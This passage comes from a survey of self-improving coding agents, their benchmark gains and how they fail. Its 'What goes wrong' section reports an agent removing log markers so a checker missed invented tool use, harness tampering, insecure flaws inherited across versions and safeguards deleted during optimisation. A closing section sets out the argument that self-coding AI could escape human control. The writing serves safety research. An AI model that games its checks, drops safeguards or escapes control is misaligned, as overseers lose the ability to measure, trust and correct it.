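Some of the improvements also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the starting scaffold solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the final one solved 59.5%. With o3-mini, the score rose from 23.0% to 33.0%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements are general, but the gains on Polyglot were much smaller. The scaffold from the Polyglot run, which used o3-mini to solve the tasks, raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6% to 36.8%, a gain of about three tasks out of 225 for each model.

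The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change its model's weights. Nor could it change the search procedure, which includes the formula for choosing parents, the archive and the staged tests. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a later version could rewrite its own training code and produce a new model, but they did not try this because of the cost. (Even with the search procedure out of reach, some versions gamed a checker in a side experiment, as Sakana AI reports.)

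### How much of the gain could be luck

Testing many versions and reporting the best score tends to overstate how good that version is. Suppose 80 versions each have a true success rate of 50% and each tries 200 tasks. The standard error of a score, its typical error from chance, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The highest of the 80 scores will on average be about 2.4 standard errors, or 8 to 9 points, above the true rate. The top-scoring version would appear to solve 58% or 59% of the tasks, although none of the edits had helped. With only 60 tasks per version, the gap would be about 16 points.

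The gain on SWE-bench is too large to come only from picking the luckiest version. If every version's true success rate had stayed at the starting agent's 20%, the best of 80 would have scored about 27% on 200 tasks, not 50%. But the 50% is probably somewhat too high, because the 200 tasks include the 60 used to decide which versions got the longer test. For example, a version with a true rate of 45% might get lucky and solve 58% of those 60. If it then solved 45% of the other 140, its total would be 49%. Scoring it only on the 140 would remove that error.

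On Polyglot, the best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks used in the search but only 30.7% of the full benchmark, while the starting agent solved about 14% of both. The gain was therefore nearly a third smaller on the full benchmark. Because the full benchmark includes those 50 tasks, the gain on the remaining tasks was smaller still.

Testing on tasks that played no part in the search is an even better check. The agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent, and did almost as well as the agent from the Polyglot run. This is strong evidence that the SWE-bench run found some generally useful changes. The agent from the Polyglot run solved 24.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent, a gain small enough to be chance.

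These checks also help address the risk that information about the answers ended up in the scaffold, since o1 saw the hidden tests of failed tasks. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of this in the logs and edits, and hints about SWE-bench tests would have been of little use on Polyglot.

Some systems use hidden tests throughout the search. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) describes AIDE², which keeps a rewrite of itself only after a hidden evaluation. This stops the system from reading the answers, but a rewrite can still be kept because it scored well by chance. If the same hidden tasks decide 80 rewrites, the winner's score on them is inflated, so an unbiased estimate needs a separate set of tasks that nobody uses until the search is over.

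### Four other designs

Two years before the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues tried a smaller version of the idea in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023). They wrote a short program, the improver, that takes another program and a scoring function, prompts GPT-4 for better versions and returns the one with the highest score. Given the averaging function and its tests, the improver would be a simple repair system. The improver is itself a program, so they also ran it on its own code. They scored each new improver by how well it improved solutions to another problem, learning a hidden rule from examples, some of them mislabeled.

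GPT-4 rewrote the improver to use better search strategies, some of which resembled methods published after the model's training data ended. On new instances of the problem, the average score over five runs rose with one to three rounds of self-improvement. One improved version also beat the original on five tasks it had not trained on, though by only 1.5 points on one of them. With GPT-3.5, by contrast, only three of 25 runs gained 3% or more, and performance got worse on average.

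In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) gave an agent access to its entire codebase. In each round, the best version so far reads the records of earlier versions, chooses an improvement and codes it. Accuracy makes up half of a version's score, and cost and speed a quarter each. Saving $4 per problem counts as much as solving an extra 20% of the problems, so this scoring could favour a cheaper agent that writes worse patches.

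The agent's success rate on 50 SWE-bench tasks rose from 17% to 53% over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000. The last four versions scored 44%, 27%, 53% and 51%. Some of this variation is noise, because the standard error with 50 tasks is about seven points, and 53% is the best of 16 scores. The average of the last seven versions, about 45%, is probably a fairer estimate and is still far above the first four versions' average of about 17%.

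The same method achieved little on hard maths and science questions. The agent could pass these to a reasoning model, o3-mini, which by itself scored 87% on the maths set and 79% on the science set, while the whole agent averaged 76%. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the reasoning steps added to the scaffold interrupted the model's own reasoning. A better scaffold can make up for missing tools, but it helps less when the model already does well alone.

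In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed prompt determined how o1 looked for improvements. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from a team with the same lead researcher, puts the code that proposes changes into the same program as the code that solves tasks, so the agent can rewrite both. This should matter most outside programming, because getting better at reviewing papers, for example, doesn't make an agent better at editing code. The main experiments kept the rules for choosing parents and scoring versions fixed.

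The researchers ran each method five times and kept separate tasks for the final test. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the system's score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. Its score for predicting whether a conference accepted a paper rose from 0% to 71%, compared with 63% for a human-designed reviewer agent. The starting score was 0% because the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the format. The Darwin Gödel Machine scored 59% on this task after the researchers adapted its prompts by hand, and the difference between the two systems was not statistically significant.

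One experiment tested the improver separately. The researchers took improvers that had developed on paper review and a robotics task, froze them, and had them build agents for grading solutions to olympiad maths problems. After 50 rounds, the resulting graders were 63% accurate, while those built by the original improver still scored 0%. Transferring only the improver gave a gain of 62 points, and transferring only the task-solving code gave 10. The transferred improvers had features such as a log of each version's scores and notes for later rounds. According to one note, the latest version was accepting 94% of papers because the previous round had overcorrected. The note also listed stricter criteria for the next round.

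This is good evidence that a system can get better at improving agents, although the 0% again reflects a formatting failure. But the advantage didn't last when both systems could keep editing their improvers. After 200 rounds, the one with the transferred improver reached 64% and the one that started from scratch reached 61%, which was not a significant difference. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

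The Darwin Gödel Machine bases each edit on one failed attempt, and that failure may reflect a general weakness or something peculiar to the task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system that can also compare one agent's attempts at two tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task. The comparisons use stored logs, so they need no extra test runs.

Suppose each task depends on ten parts of the scaffold, one of which is faulty. After one failure, the fault could be in any of the ten. If a second task fails for the same reason and shares only three of those parts, the fault must be among the three, so editing one of them at random has a one in three chance of changing the faulty part, up from one in ten. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this, assuming that the failures have a common cause.

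The researchers compared their system with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine that chooses parents by the success of all their descendants. Both systems used a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and were limited to 24 edits and 200 task attempts. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the new system improved from 68.3% to 78.3%, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 73.3%, a difference of three tasks. On Polyglot, the new system improved from 50.8% to 93.2%, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9%. The Polyglot result is much more convincing, although 200 attempts allow only about eight per version and the researchers ran few repeats.

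The table compares the five systems, none of which changes the model's weights. Its last column includes only results on tasks outside the search, because selection affects these least.

| System | What it can edit | What guides the search | Result on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | The improver program | Score on one kind of problem | 21.2% to 75.1% on a logic problem, smaller gains on four others |
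| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its scaffold | Benchmark score and number of children | 14.2% to 28.9% on Polyglot after a SWE-bench run |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Its scaffold | Accuracy, cost and speed | None in the main experiment |
| Hyperagents | Its scaffold, including the code that proposes changes | Task score and number of children | 0% to 71% on paper review |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Its scaffold | Results of a version and its descendants | 16.7% to 26.7% on SWE-bench Pro after a Polyglot run |

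The largest gains on SWE-bench came from the weakest starting agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent started at 20% and 17% and gained 30 points or more. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, lists smaller gains for HarnessFix, which went from 45.3% to 57.3%, and Live-SWE-agent, which went from 70.6% to 75.4%. These systems use different models and sets of tasks, and an agent that starts at 70% has less room to improve, but the pattern fits the shrinking gains that Yampolskiy expected from self-improvement within a fixed method.

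### How AI companies use agents on their own code

The companies that build coding agents also use them to write their own software. Thubron, in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI*, collects their figures for the share of code written by AI. Anthropic's finance chief said Claude writes "90%-plus" of the company's code. Google reported 75%, up from 25% in October 2024, and Microsoft's chief executive gave a figure of 20% to 30% for some projects. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because some companies count all new code and others only the code they release. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic's figure of more than 80%, mentioned earlier, covers only code that goes into its products, while its estimate of more than 90% also includes scripts and experiments.

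By its own assessment, Anthropic's Claude wrote somewhat worse code than the company's engineers in late 2025 and about equally good code by mid-2026, and the company expected Claude's code to be strictly better within the year. The amount of code is also a problem for the engineers who review it alongside the automated Claude reviewer. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If they spent the same number of hours on review, each line would get an eighth of the attention it got in 2024. Human review declined as AI use grew at the software company that He and colleagues studied.

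The agents can do useful work on the companies' systems. In April 2026, Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years.

It is much harder to say how much this speeds up research. Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In a survey of 130 employees in March 2026, the median estimate was that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had quadrupled their output. Anthropic thinks the real figure is somewhat lower, and cites research by the evaluation group METR in which developers overestimated how much AI helped them.

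Anthropic has a test in which Claude makes a piece of training code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 sped the code up about 3 times, and a year later Mythos Preview sped it up about 52 times. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. This is fast progress on a task that matters for building AI, but speed is easy to measure, and much research consists of deciding what to try and interpreting unclear results.

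In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). If Claude did that share instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work would take 74% of the original time, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. If Claude's help also doubled the pace of the remaining work, the speed-up would be about 2.7 times. Even a very fast agent can therefore speed up research only modestly while people, or experiments that take a fixed time to run, account for most of the work.

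## What goes wrong when a system edits itself

Systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine choose between versions of themselves using a score that only approximates what their designers want. In experiments, this gap has led systems to game their evaluators, pass security flaws on to later versions, and lose safeguards that nobody meant to remove.

### Gaming the evaluator

Language models sometimes write output for a tool they never ran. Zhang and colleagues noticed that when Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a very long context, it would write a test command and an invented result as plain text, without running anything. According to Sakana AI, the Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes took such an invented log as proof that its changes had passed their tests. The researchers therefore ran a side experiment in which a version's score depended on fixing this problem.

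The scaffold added markers to the log whenever a tool really ran. A model that imitated the log tended to copy the markers, so the checker searched the model's own text for them. On each of three SWE-bench tasks, a version earned one point if the checker found no invented tool use, and a second point if the model also used a tool every time the scaffold called it. The version's score was its average over the three tasks.

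Over 150 rounds, the best genuine improvement scored 1.67 out of 2. Its ancestors had improved the record of tool calls and tried fixes such as deleting invented results from the model's text. Another version scored a perfect 2 after two edits. It had removed the markers from the log, although it had been instructed not to change them. Without the markers, the checker reported no invented tool use, even though the problem remained.

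The agent may not have been trying to cheat, since the edit looks like a tidy-up that replaces the markers with a more structured record of each tool call. But selection depends only on the score, so an edit that disables the checker does as well as one that solves the problem. Suppose that one in every 100 proposed edits happens to disable the checker. Over 150 rounds, there is a 78% chance of at least one such edit. It gets a top score, so the system is likely to choose it as a parent, and its descendants inherit the change. No genuine fix can then score higher. In ordinary repair, a patch that overfits its tests damages one program, but this patch distorted the measurement of every version descended from it.

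Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checker's code from the agent while it edited itself. They found that gaming was more common when the agent could see this code, though they give no counts. Hiding the code didn't protect the markers, which were in files the agent could edit. The researchers caught the change because the archive records every edit that led to each version.

A badly prepared benchmark can also let an agent cheat without editing anything. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, found that Hyperagents' coding tasks came with the project's full version history, which included the hidden tests and the reference solution. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found and used them. The Darwin Gödel Machine had the same leak. Roesner and Kohno think the older models in the published experiments may not have exploited it, so it isn't clear whether the leak inflated the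 Polyglot scores in the previous section.

Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, looked for tampering in the published records of five systems. They used a language model, GPT 5.6 Luna, to check every round of edits for changes that corrupt how a system runs, scores, selects or records its versions. One of their examples is a two-line edit that overwrites the measured accuracy with 100%. The model flagged tampering in 63.1% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's rounds and 73.6% of Hyperagents', but only 18.3% of the rounds of AFlow, a system that searches for better workflows. Some of the flagged changes persisted in the ancestry of the best agents.

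These percentages could be far off. When the researchers planted tampering in real edits, the model located 74.9% of it but also flagged 6.3% of harmless edits made to look similar. If every edit had a 6.3% chance of a false alarm, the model would flag 48% of clean rounds of ten edits. The audit also defines tampering broadly, without requiring that the agent meant to cheat or that the change raised its score. It is reasonable evidence that tampering occurs in ordinary runs, but much weaker evidence of how often it occurs.

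### Flaws that pass to later versions

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a self-perpetuating flaw in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. It has three steps:

1. Change the compiler so that whenever it translates the login program, it adds a back door that lets an intruder in.
2. Change it again so that whenever it translates the compiler itself, it adds both of these changes to the result.
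3. Translate the altered compiler once, install it, and then delete both changes from the source code.

Anyone who reads the source code now finds nothing wrong. But compiling that clean source with the installed compiler produces another compiler with the back door. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

Roesner and Kohno asked whether something similar could happen to coding agents, since the old version of a self-modifying agent writes the new one. They assumed an attacker who controlled only the benchmark, not the agent or its model. They evolved three systems for 4 to 12 rounds on a benchmark in which insecure solutions scored well. Then they gave each evolved agent ten ordinary tasks, three times each, and counted the solutions that skipped a standard check that a website is genuine.

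The attack worked on the Self-Improving Coding Agent and on Hyperagents without any change to either system. In all five runs, the evolved agents wrote insecure code in 30 of 30 attempts, while agents evolved on an untampered version of the benchmark never did. Agents evolved on the tampered benchmark also wrote insecure code in 10 to 15 of 15 attempts on tasks that used the internet only in passing, such as looking up a city's coordinates.

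The attack failed against the original Darwin Gödel Machine. The system is instructed to make general improvements to the agent instead of fixes for particular tasks, and in early trials it never produced the kind of tool the attack needed. Its designers had apparently written these instructions to limit overfitting, without considering security. The attack succeeded only after Roesner and Kohno changed the instructions, which a real attacker could not do, and even then with only one of the three models they tried.

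The kind of flaw also mattered. Of the five kinds they tried at first, only the skipped check worked reliably. They later got two more to work partly, and one of these appeared in 15 to 43 of 48 solutions, depending on the system.

The researchers then kept evolving one tampered agent from each system to see whether the flaw would disappear. The table shows how many of 30 later solutions were still insecure.

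| Benchmark for the extra rounds | Darwin Gödel Machine (altered) | Self-Improving Coding Agent | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| Clean | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| General security tests | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Tests aimed at this flaw | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Clean rounds had almost no effect, because code that skips the security check still does its job and an agent loses no points for writing it. Only tests written with knowledge of the flaw helped, and only Hyperagents removed the bad instruction completely. The Self-Improving Coding Agent limited the instruction to certain cases, and the Darwin Gödel Machine added a safe tool but kept the unsafe one.

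Unlike Thompson's back door, these flaws are visible in the agent's scaffold as tools or plain English instructions, so an engineer who read the scaffold would probably spot them. But the Self-Improving Coding Agent's committee of three language-model reviewers approved the insecure instructions. In one run, the agent called the instruction a "security anti-pattern" and proposed softening it, but the committee only asked for simpler wording, and the instruction survived. When Roesner and Kohno added a reviewer that could veto insecure changes, it approved the first insecure change, and half of the resulting solutions were insecure. In the next round it rejected a similar change, and all the solutions were safe. This was a single test with one model, so it shows little about how well such reviewers usually work.

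The experiments show that the attack is possible but give less evidence of how likely it is. The benchmark contained only tampered tasks, and nobody knows whether a few bad tasks among hundreds of good ones would have the same effect. As far as Roesner and Kohno know, nobody yet uses these systems to write production code.

Coding agents can fix a flaw in one session and write the same type of flaw in the next. In *PRECEPT*, Guo, Patir and colleagues (2026) showed three coding agents a security test that their code had failed, and the agents fixed the flaw 85.7% of the time. In a new session, they wrote the same type of flaw in 26.7% of attempts, compared with 27.5% for agents that had never seen the first flaw. None of the agents had saved the lesson, so it was lost when the conversation ended.

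To reduce repeated flaws, Guo and colleagues have the agent read a library of security principles before every task. After each round of failures, a language model proposes revisions to the library. The system keeps a revision only if new runs show that it makes the code more secure without making it work noticeably less often. This cut repeated flaws to 11.5%, compared with 15.0% when the agents kept their own notes. But the method assumes that nobody has tampered with the tasks and tests, and Roesner and Kohno's attacker tampers with them.

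### Why safeguards disappear

A safety check usually makes a task slower or more likely to fail. An agent that asks the owner before deleting a file uses an extra step, and if the owner never answers, the task fails. If the score counts only finished tasks, a version without the check will often score higher, and the harm the check prevents may be too rare to show up in the tests.

Liu and Long (2026), in *Masked Erosion*, measured how quickly self-editing agents lose their safeguards. They gave agents four written safeguards and ran 411 self-improvement loops in two settings. In one, the agents worked with notes that sometimes held other people's passwords, and in the other, they cleared old entries from a simulated computer service. In most of the loops, the proposed edit in each round was to delete one safeguard at random. An acceptance rule then compared the old and new versions on a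 batch of tasks, usually 40, of which about a tenth contained a trap.

The simplest rule keeps any new version that solves more tasks than the old one. In the password setting, deleting a safeguard had almost no effect on success, but this rule still accepted 48% of the deletions, mostly because of chance variation in the scores. After eight rounds, five of six loops had become unsafe, and four of those had no safeguards left.

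A stricter rule required a statistically significant improvement. It accepted only 4% of the deletions, and all six loops stayed safe. But it also rejected most good changes, accepting only 8% of edits that truly raised the success rate by 7.5 points, compared with 96% for the simple rule.

A strict statistical test does not reliably preserve safeguards that lower performance. When agents in the simulated service had a tight limit on steps, they solved 30% of ordinary tasks with all four safeguards and 100% with none. Deleting a safeguard was therefore a real improvement in performance, and the strict rule accepted it. Seven of 12 loops lost protection under the strict rule, compared with 11 of 12 under the simple one.

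Using more tests can make this worse. Suppose that deleting a check raises the success rate by 15 points, and that the difference between the two versions on a single task has a standard deviation of 50 points. At the usual 5% significance level, the strict rule would accept the deletion about 38% of the time with 20 tasks, 60% with 40 and 95% with 120. The same pattern appeared when So and colleagues made one safeguard lower the success rate by 15 points. All six loops stayed safe with 20 tasks per batch, and all six became unsafe with 40.

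A system can also delete a safeguard without any measurable effect if another safeguard prevents the same harm. One loop rejected any version that caused new harm on the batch's trap tasks, but it still accepted three safeguard deletions in a row. The final version misused passwords in 2.5% of runs with the original model and 57.5% with a weaker one, Qwen3-30B. With two stronger models the figure was at most 5%, so the danger comes mainly when someone moves an evolved scaffold to a cheaper model without testing it again.

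Restoring the original safety text after every edit kept the overlapping safeguards in place. So did testing what happens when each remaining safeguard is removed, which took 30 extra runs per safeguard. Neither defence is complete. GEPA, a widely used tool that rewrites prompts, left every safety rule unchanged in the researchers' tests, but a weaker model still misused passwords with two of the three final versions, apparently because of GEPA's other changes.

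### Losing and recovering safe behaviour

Training that changes a model's weights can erode safety even when there is no written rule to delete. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) measured how often Qwen, Gemma and Llama models refused harmful requests while they trained on tasks they generated or attempted themselves. Refusal rates started at 96% to 99% and fell to between 70% and 75% after 500 training steps, with most of the loss in the first 200. The pattern was the same for all three models and for two training methods. The training rewarded ability and did nothing to preserve refusals.

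Agents that learn by saving notes have a similar problem. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that agents became less safe even when all their saved experience came from harmless tasks, because the notes made them more likely to carry out requests. Adding examples of refusals reduced the unsafe behaviour but made the agents refuse harmless requests too. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) describes an agent that operates a computer through its screen. It completed 39.5% of unsafe tasks before it modified itself and 55.3% afterwards.

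A system can recover safe behaviour, but finding a failure does not by itself fix it. The permission-checking programs described earlier became unsafe when the rules changed, because language models had removed a check as an optimisation and the new rules needed it. Zhang and colleagues repeated their experiment 48 times with search code from the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar system. In 22 runs, the system kept choosing an unsafe program until round 100, although its archive always contained a correct one. The unsafe programs still had the high scores they had earned under the old rules, because the scores had not been updated.

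When the researchers reran the tests on the stored programs, all 48 runs switched to programs that passed. Three of the 48 were still unsafe on a separate set of tests, which included combinations of events missing from the main tests. Rerunning tests therefore helps only with the faults those tests cover.

A system can also fail by keeping an unsafe version. Many systems keep the current version if no proposed change passes the tests, which is sensible only if that version is safe. Zhang and colleagues started from 42 failing programs and had two models propose repairs. In 14 cases, neither the current program nor any proposal passed. Keeping the current program left all 14 unsafe, while going back to the original correct program made them all safe.

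The starting point for the next edit also matters. Three weaker models spent six rounds repairing the same 42 programs. When they edited the failing version, 14 programs were still unsafe at the end, compared with one when they edited the original. Most of the difference came from one model, and stronger models repaired nearly all the programs from either starting point.

Optimisation still helped with these precautions in place. In the main experiment, which followed 288 sets of programs, the versions with full checks ended up correct and cost over 43% less to run than the originals. That figure excludes the cost of testing, which can exceed the savings if a program runs only a few times.

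### What the defences have in common

In most of these failures, the system could change something its designers relied on, such as a marker, an instruction or a written rule. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, argue that any safeguard a system can edit becomes another thing for it to optimise. The common remedy is to keep the evaluator and the system's permissions where the system can't change them. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) recommends that a scaffold never control its own permissions, grading code or logs. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) follows the same principle and accepts only edits to the scaffold itself.

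Protecting an evaluator from edits can take little work. *Harmony Harness* (2026) copies the scoring files before every edit and restores them afterwards, so changes to them have no effect. But a protected evaluator can still be flawed. Some of the scaffolds in the same experiments scored well without touching the scoring files, by assuming that every bug was the same kind. *Infinity Machine* (2026), a research agent that edits its own scaffold, had its grading code in a separate environment, but two of the graders its operators had written were exploitable for a full round before being fixed.

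People also have to keep a locked evaluator up to date, because the system can't. In the permission experiments, retesting programs against the new rules before running them took 23% more tests. A fixed evaluator limits how far a system can improve, since the system can't learn to judge its own changes better.

Isolation means running the system in a sandbox, a closed environment with no access to other machines and often no internet. The Darwin Gödel Machine's designers used a sandbox and set a time limit on each run. Some tasks need the internet, however. *Evo-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models improve scaffolds, left web access on for search tasks and used a model to check the complete records of every run for signs that an agent had looked up the answers.

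A sandbox protects the outside world from the system while it runs, but it doesn't protect the benchmark from what is already inside, as the leaked version history showed. It also offers no protection once someone uses the evolved agent outside it. Roesner and Kohno evolved and tested their agents in closed containers, and the agents still ended up with insecure behavior.

Zhang and colleagues discovered the missing markers from a full record of versions. Storing such a record costs little, but someone has to read it. Language models can do some of the reading cheaply. In the tampering study, GPT 5.6 Luna checked 1,801 code samples for about $8 and found 75% of the planted tampering, while a larger model found 87% but cost $244. The record is useful only if the system can't rewrite it, so logs belong outside the sandbox.

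Rollback means returning to an earlier version when the current one turns out to be bad. It discards any useful changes made since that version, which needs testing again. When the rules changed in the permission experiments, the researchers looked at the latest version in each of 72 runs that had passed all the old tests. Under the new rules, 20 of these were unsafe and another 15 made other mistakes. If no stored version passes, the safe choice is to stop the system until one does.

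Rollback also depends on knowing when a flaw appeared. Going back five versions does not help if the bad instruction entered ten versions ago. Rollback also does not undo anything the system has already done. Text and code are easy to restore exactly, but Lin and colleagues point out that nobody can precisely reverse a single change to a model's weights. A developer can reload a saved copy of the old weights, but this discards everything the model has learned since.

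Human review can catch problems that nobody thought to test for, but it takes the most work of these defences. Infinity Machine reduces that work by holding a change for review only if its gain is suspiciously large, and in autonomous mode it can approve even those changes automatically after three further checks. Reviewers could read all 80 versions from a two-week run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, but not all the code that agents now write. Guo and colleagues cite a study of popular GitHub projects in which 58.2% of pull requests written by agents got no explicit review.

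Even limited supervision seems to help. Roesner and Kohno mention an experiment in which it substantially slowed the loss of safety, though the supervisors were simulated. But a reviewer who sees one change at a time can miss gradual losses. If a system has four overlapping safeguards, deleting one looks harmless, and so does deleting the next. Comparing each new version with the original as well as with its predecessor would make the total loss visible, but reviewers would have a longer list of changes to read every time.

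## The argument that self-coding machines could escape control

In the experiments above, people could stop the system, read its records and restore an older version. A more serious worry is that a system could improve itself until nobody could correct it. The mathematician I. J. Good set out the core of this argument in 1965, when he imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it "could design even better machines", and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Yampolskiy quotes the passage in *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software*, along with similar ones by Marvin Minsky and John von Neumann.

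Good's argument is about capability. In the late 2000s, the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro added a claim about motives, arguing that a system pursuing almost any goal has reason to improve itself, because a more capable system is better at reaching the goal. Yudkowsky concentrated on the feedback. Normally one part of a system optimises another, but in recursive self-improvement each gain also benefits the part that produced it.

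Several people close to the AI industry now think this process could begin soon. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario AI 2027, who expects the intelligence explosion in 2027. It also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks the systems produced this way could "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". According to the magazine, even most people who worry about AI takeover think such extreme risks are a few years away and not inevitable.

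The argument can be written as four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems can improve the code that makes them capable.
2. Each improvement makes the next one easier.
3. The evaluator misses some of what people care about.
4. People cannot check changes as fast as the systems make them.
5. So capability can grow while behaviour drifts, until people can no longer correct it.

Flawed evaluators cause trouble whether or not improvements compound, but compounding largely determines how long people have to notice and respond. If improvements do compound, people may not have enough time.

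### Can AI systems improve the code that makes them capable?

AI systems can improve themselves if people remain part of the process. Agents have raised their own benchmark scores by editing their scaffolds, and Claude writes most of Anthropic's code. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how help from AI affects progress on the models themselves. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

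It is much less certain whether AI systems can do this without people. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that most of the acceleration came from researchers using models as assistants. In a reply included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view as "AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own".

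An older objection is that a machine would need superhuman ability to start improving itself, and that nobody can build such a machine without self-improvement. Yampolskiy mentions this "Catch 22" and says the fundamental open problem is whether any system can intentionally invent a more capable one. Teams of people and machines avoid this difficulty because the people supply the skills the machine lacks. But as long as the machine needs those people, they can also stop the process by withdrawing. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role, and OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028.

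### Does each improvement make the next one easier?

Suppose the first round of self-improvement raises a system's score by 10 points on a scale with no upper limit. If each later gain is half the last, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total never passes 20. If each gain is 1.1 times the last, the total grows without limit. The table shows the total gain for four ratios between successive gains.

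| Each gain, compared with the last | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 times | 19 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 times | 41 | 65 | 88 | 100 |
| The same | 50 | 100 | 200 | None |
| 1.1 times | 61 | 159 | 573 | None |

Ratios of 0.9 and 1.1 have very different consequences, but after five rounds the totals are only 20 points apart. With noisy benchmarks, it could take many rounds to tell the ratios apart. Even with a ratio below 1, the ceiling may be high enough to be dangerous.

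The philosopher David Chalmers gave the best-known argument that improvements continue. If each system can build a slightly more capable one, repeating the step enough times leads to superintelligence. Yampolskiy notes that this assumes an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next system. Von Neumann similarly thought that when machines build other machines, the process degenerates below a critical level of complexity and can become explosive above it.

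Yampolskiy gives several reasons to expect limits. Easy gains come first, and later ones become smaller and rarer, as in the earlier example of a program that speeds itself up. There may be an upper bound on the number of worthwhile rewrites. A system may also reach a design that no small change improves, and then it has to get worse for a while before it can get better. (The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive allowed for this.)

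Experiments impose another limit. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate that the pace of progress has doubled. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the methods. If training compute grows no faster than before, better methods must account for the whole increase. If they used to provide half of all progress, they must now improve three times as fast to double the total, or 2.5 times as fast if they used to provide two-thirds.

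Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each:

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same compute, tripling discoveries takes nine times the labour. Allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra estimates that it takes 4 to 9 times the labour. She then raises the estimate to about 10 times, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

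In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Cotra finds the match with her own figure surprisingly good, but both numbers are uncertain. Developers have overestimated AI's help before, and her figure depends heavily on the assumption that labour and compute matter equally. Under that assumption, the formula requires about six times the labour for discoveries to come 2.5 times as fast. If labour mattered twice as much as compute, it would require about four times the labour, and if labour mattered half as much, about 16 times.

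By the same formula, if each step of progress triples researchers' effective labour while compute for experiments stays the same, discoveries come 1.7 times as fast. If the next step needs 1.5 times as many discoveries as the last, it takes 13% less time and progress accelerates. If it needs twice as many, it takes 15% longer and progress slows. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, which nobody has measured well.

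In the accelerating case, if the first step took six months, infinitely many steps would fit into less than four years. A real laboratory would run short of chips, electricity, data or possible improvements first, so the second premise must eventually fail. The practical question is how capable the systems would be by then.

### What METR measured

METR's estimate is the best evidence about which case holds. The main public evidence behind it is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. This answered a doubt Todd had raised in the spring in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that the apparent acceleration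 could have come from one unusually large training run.

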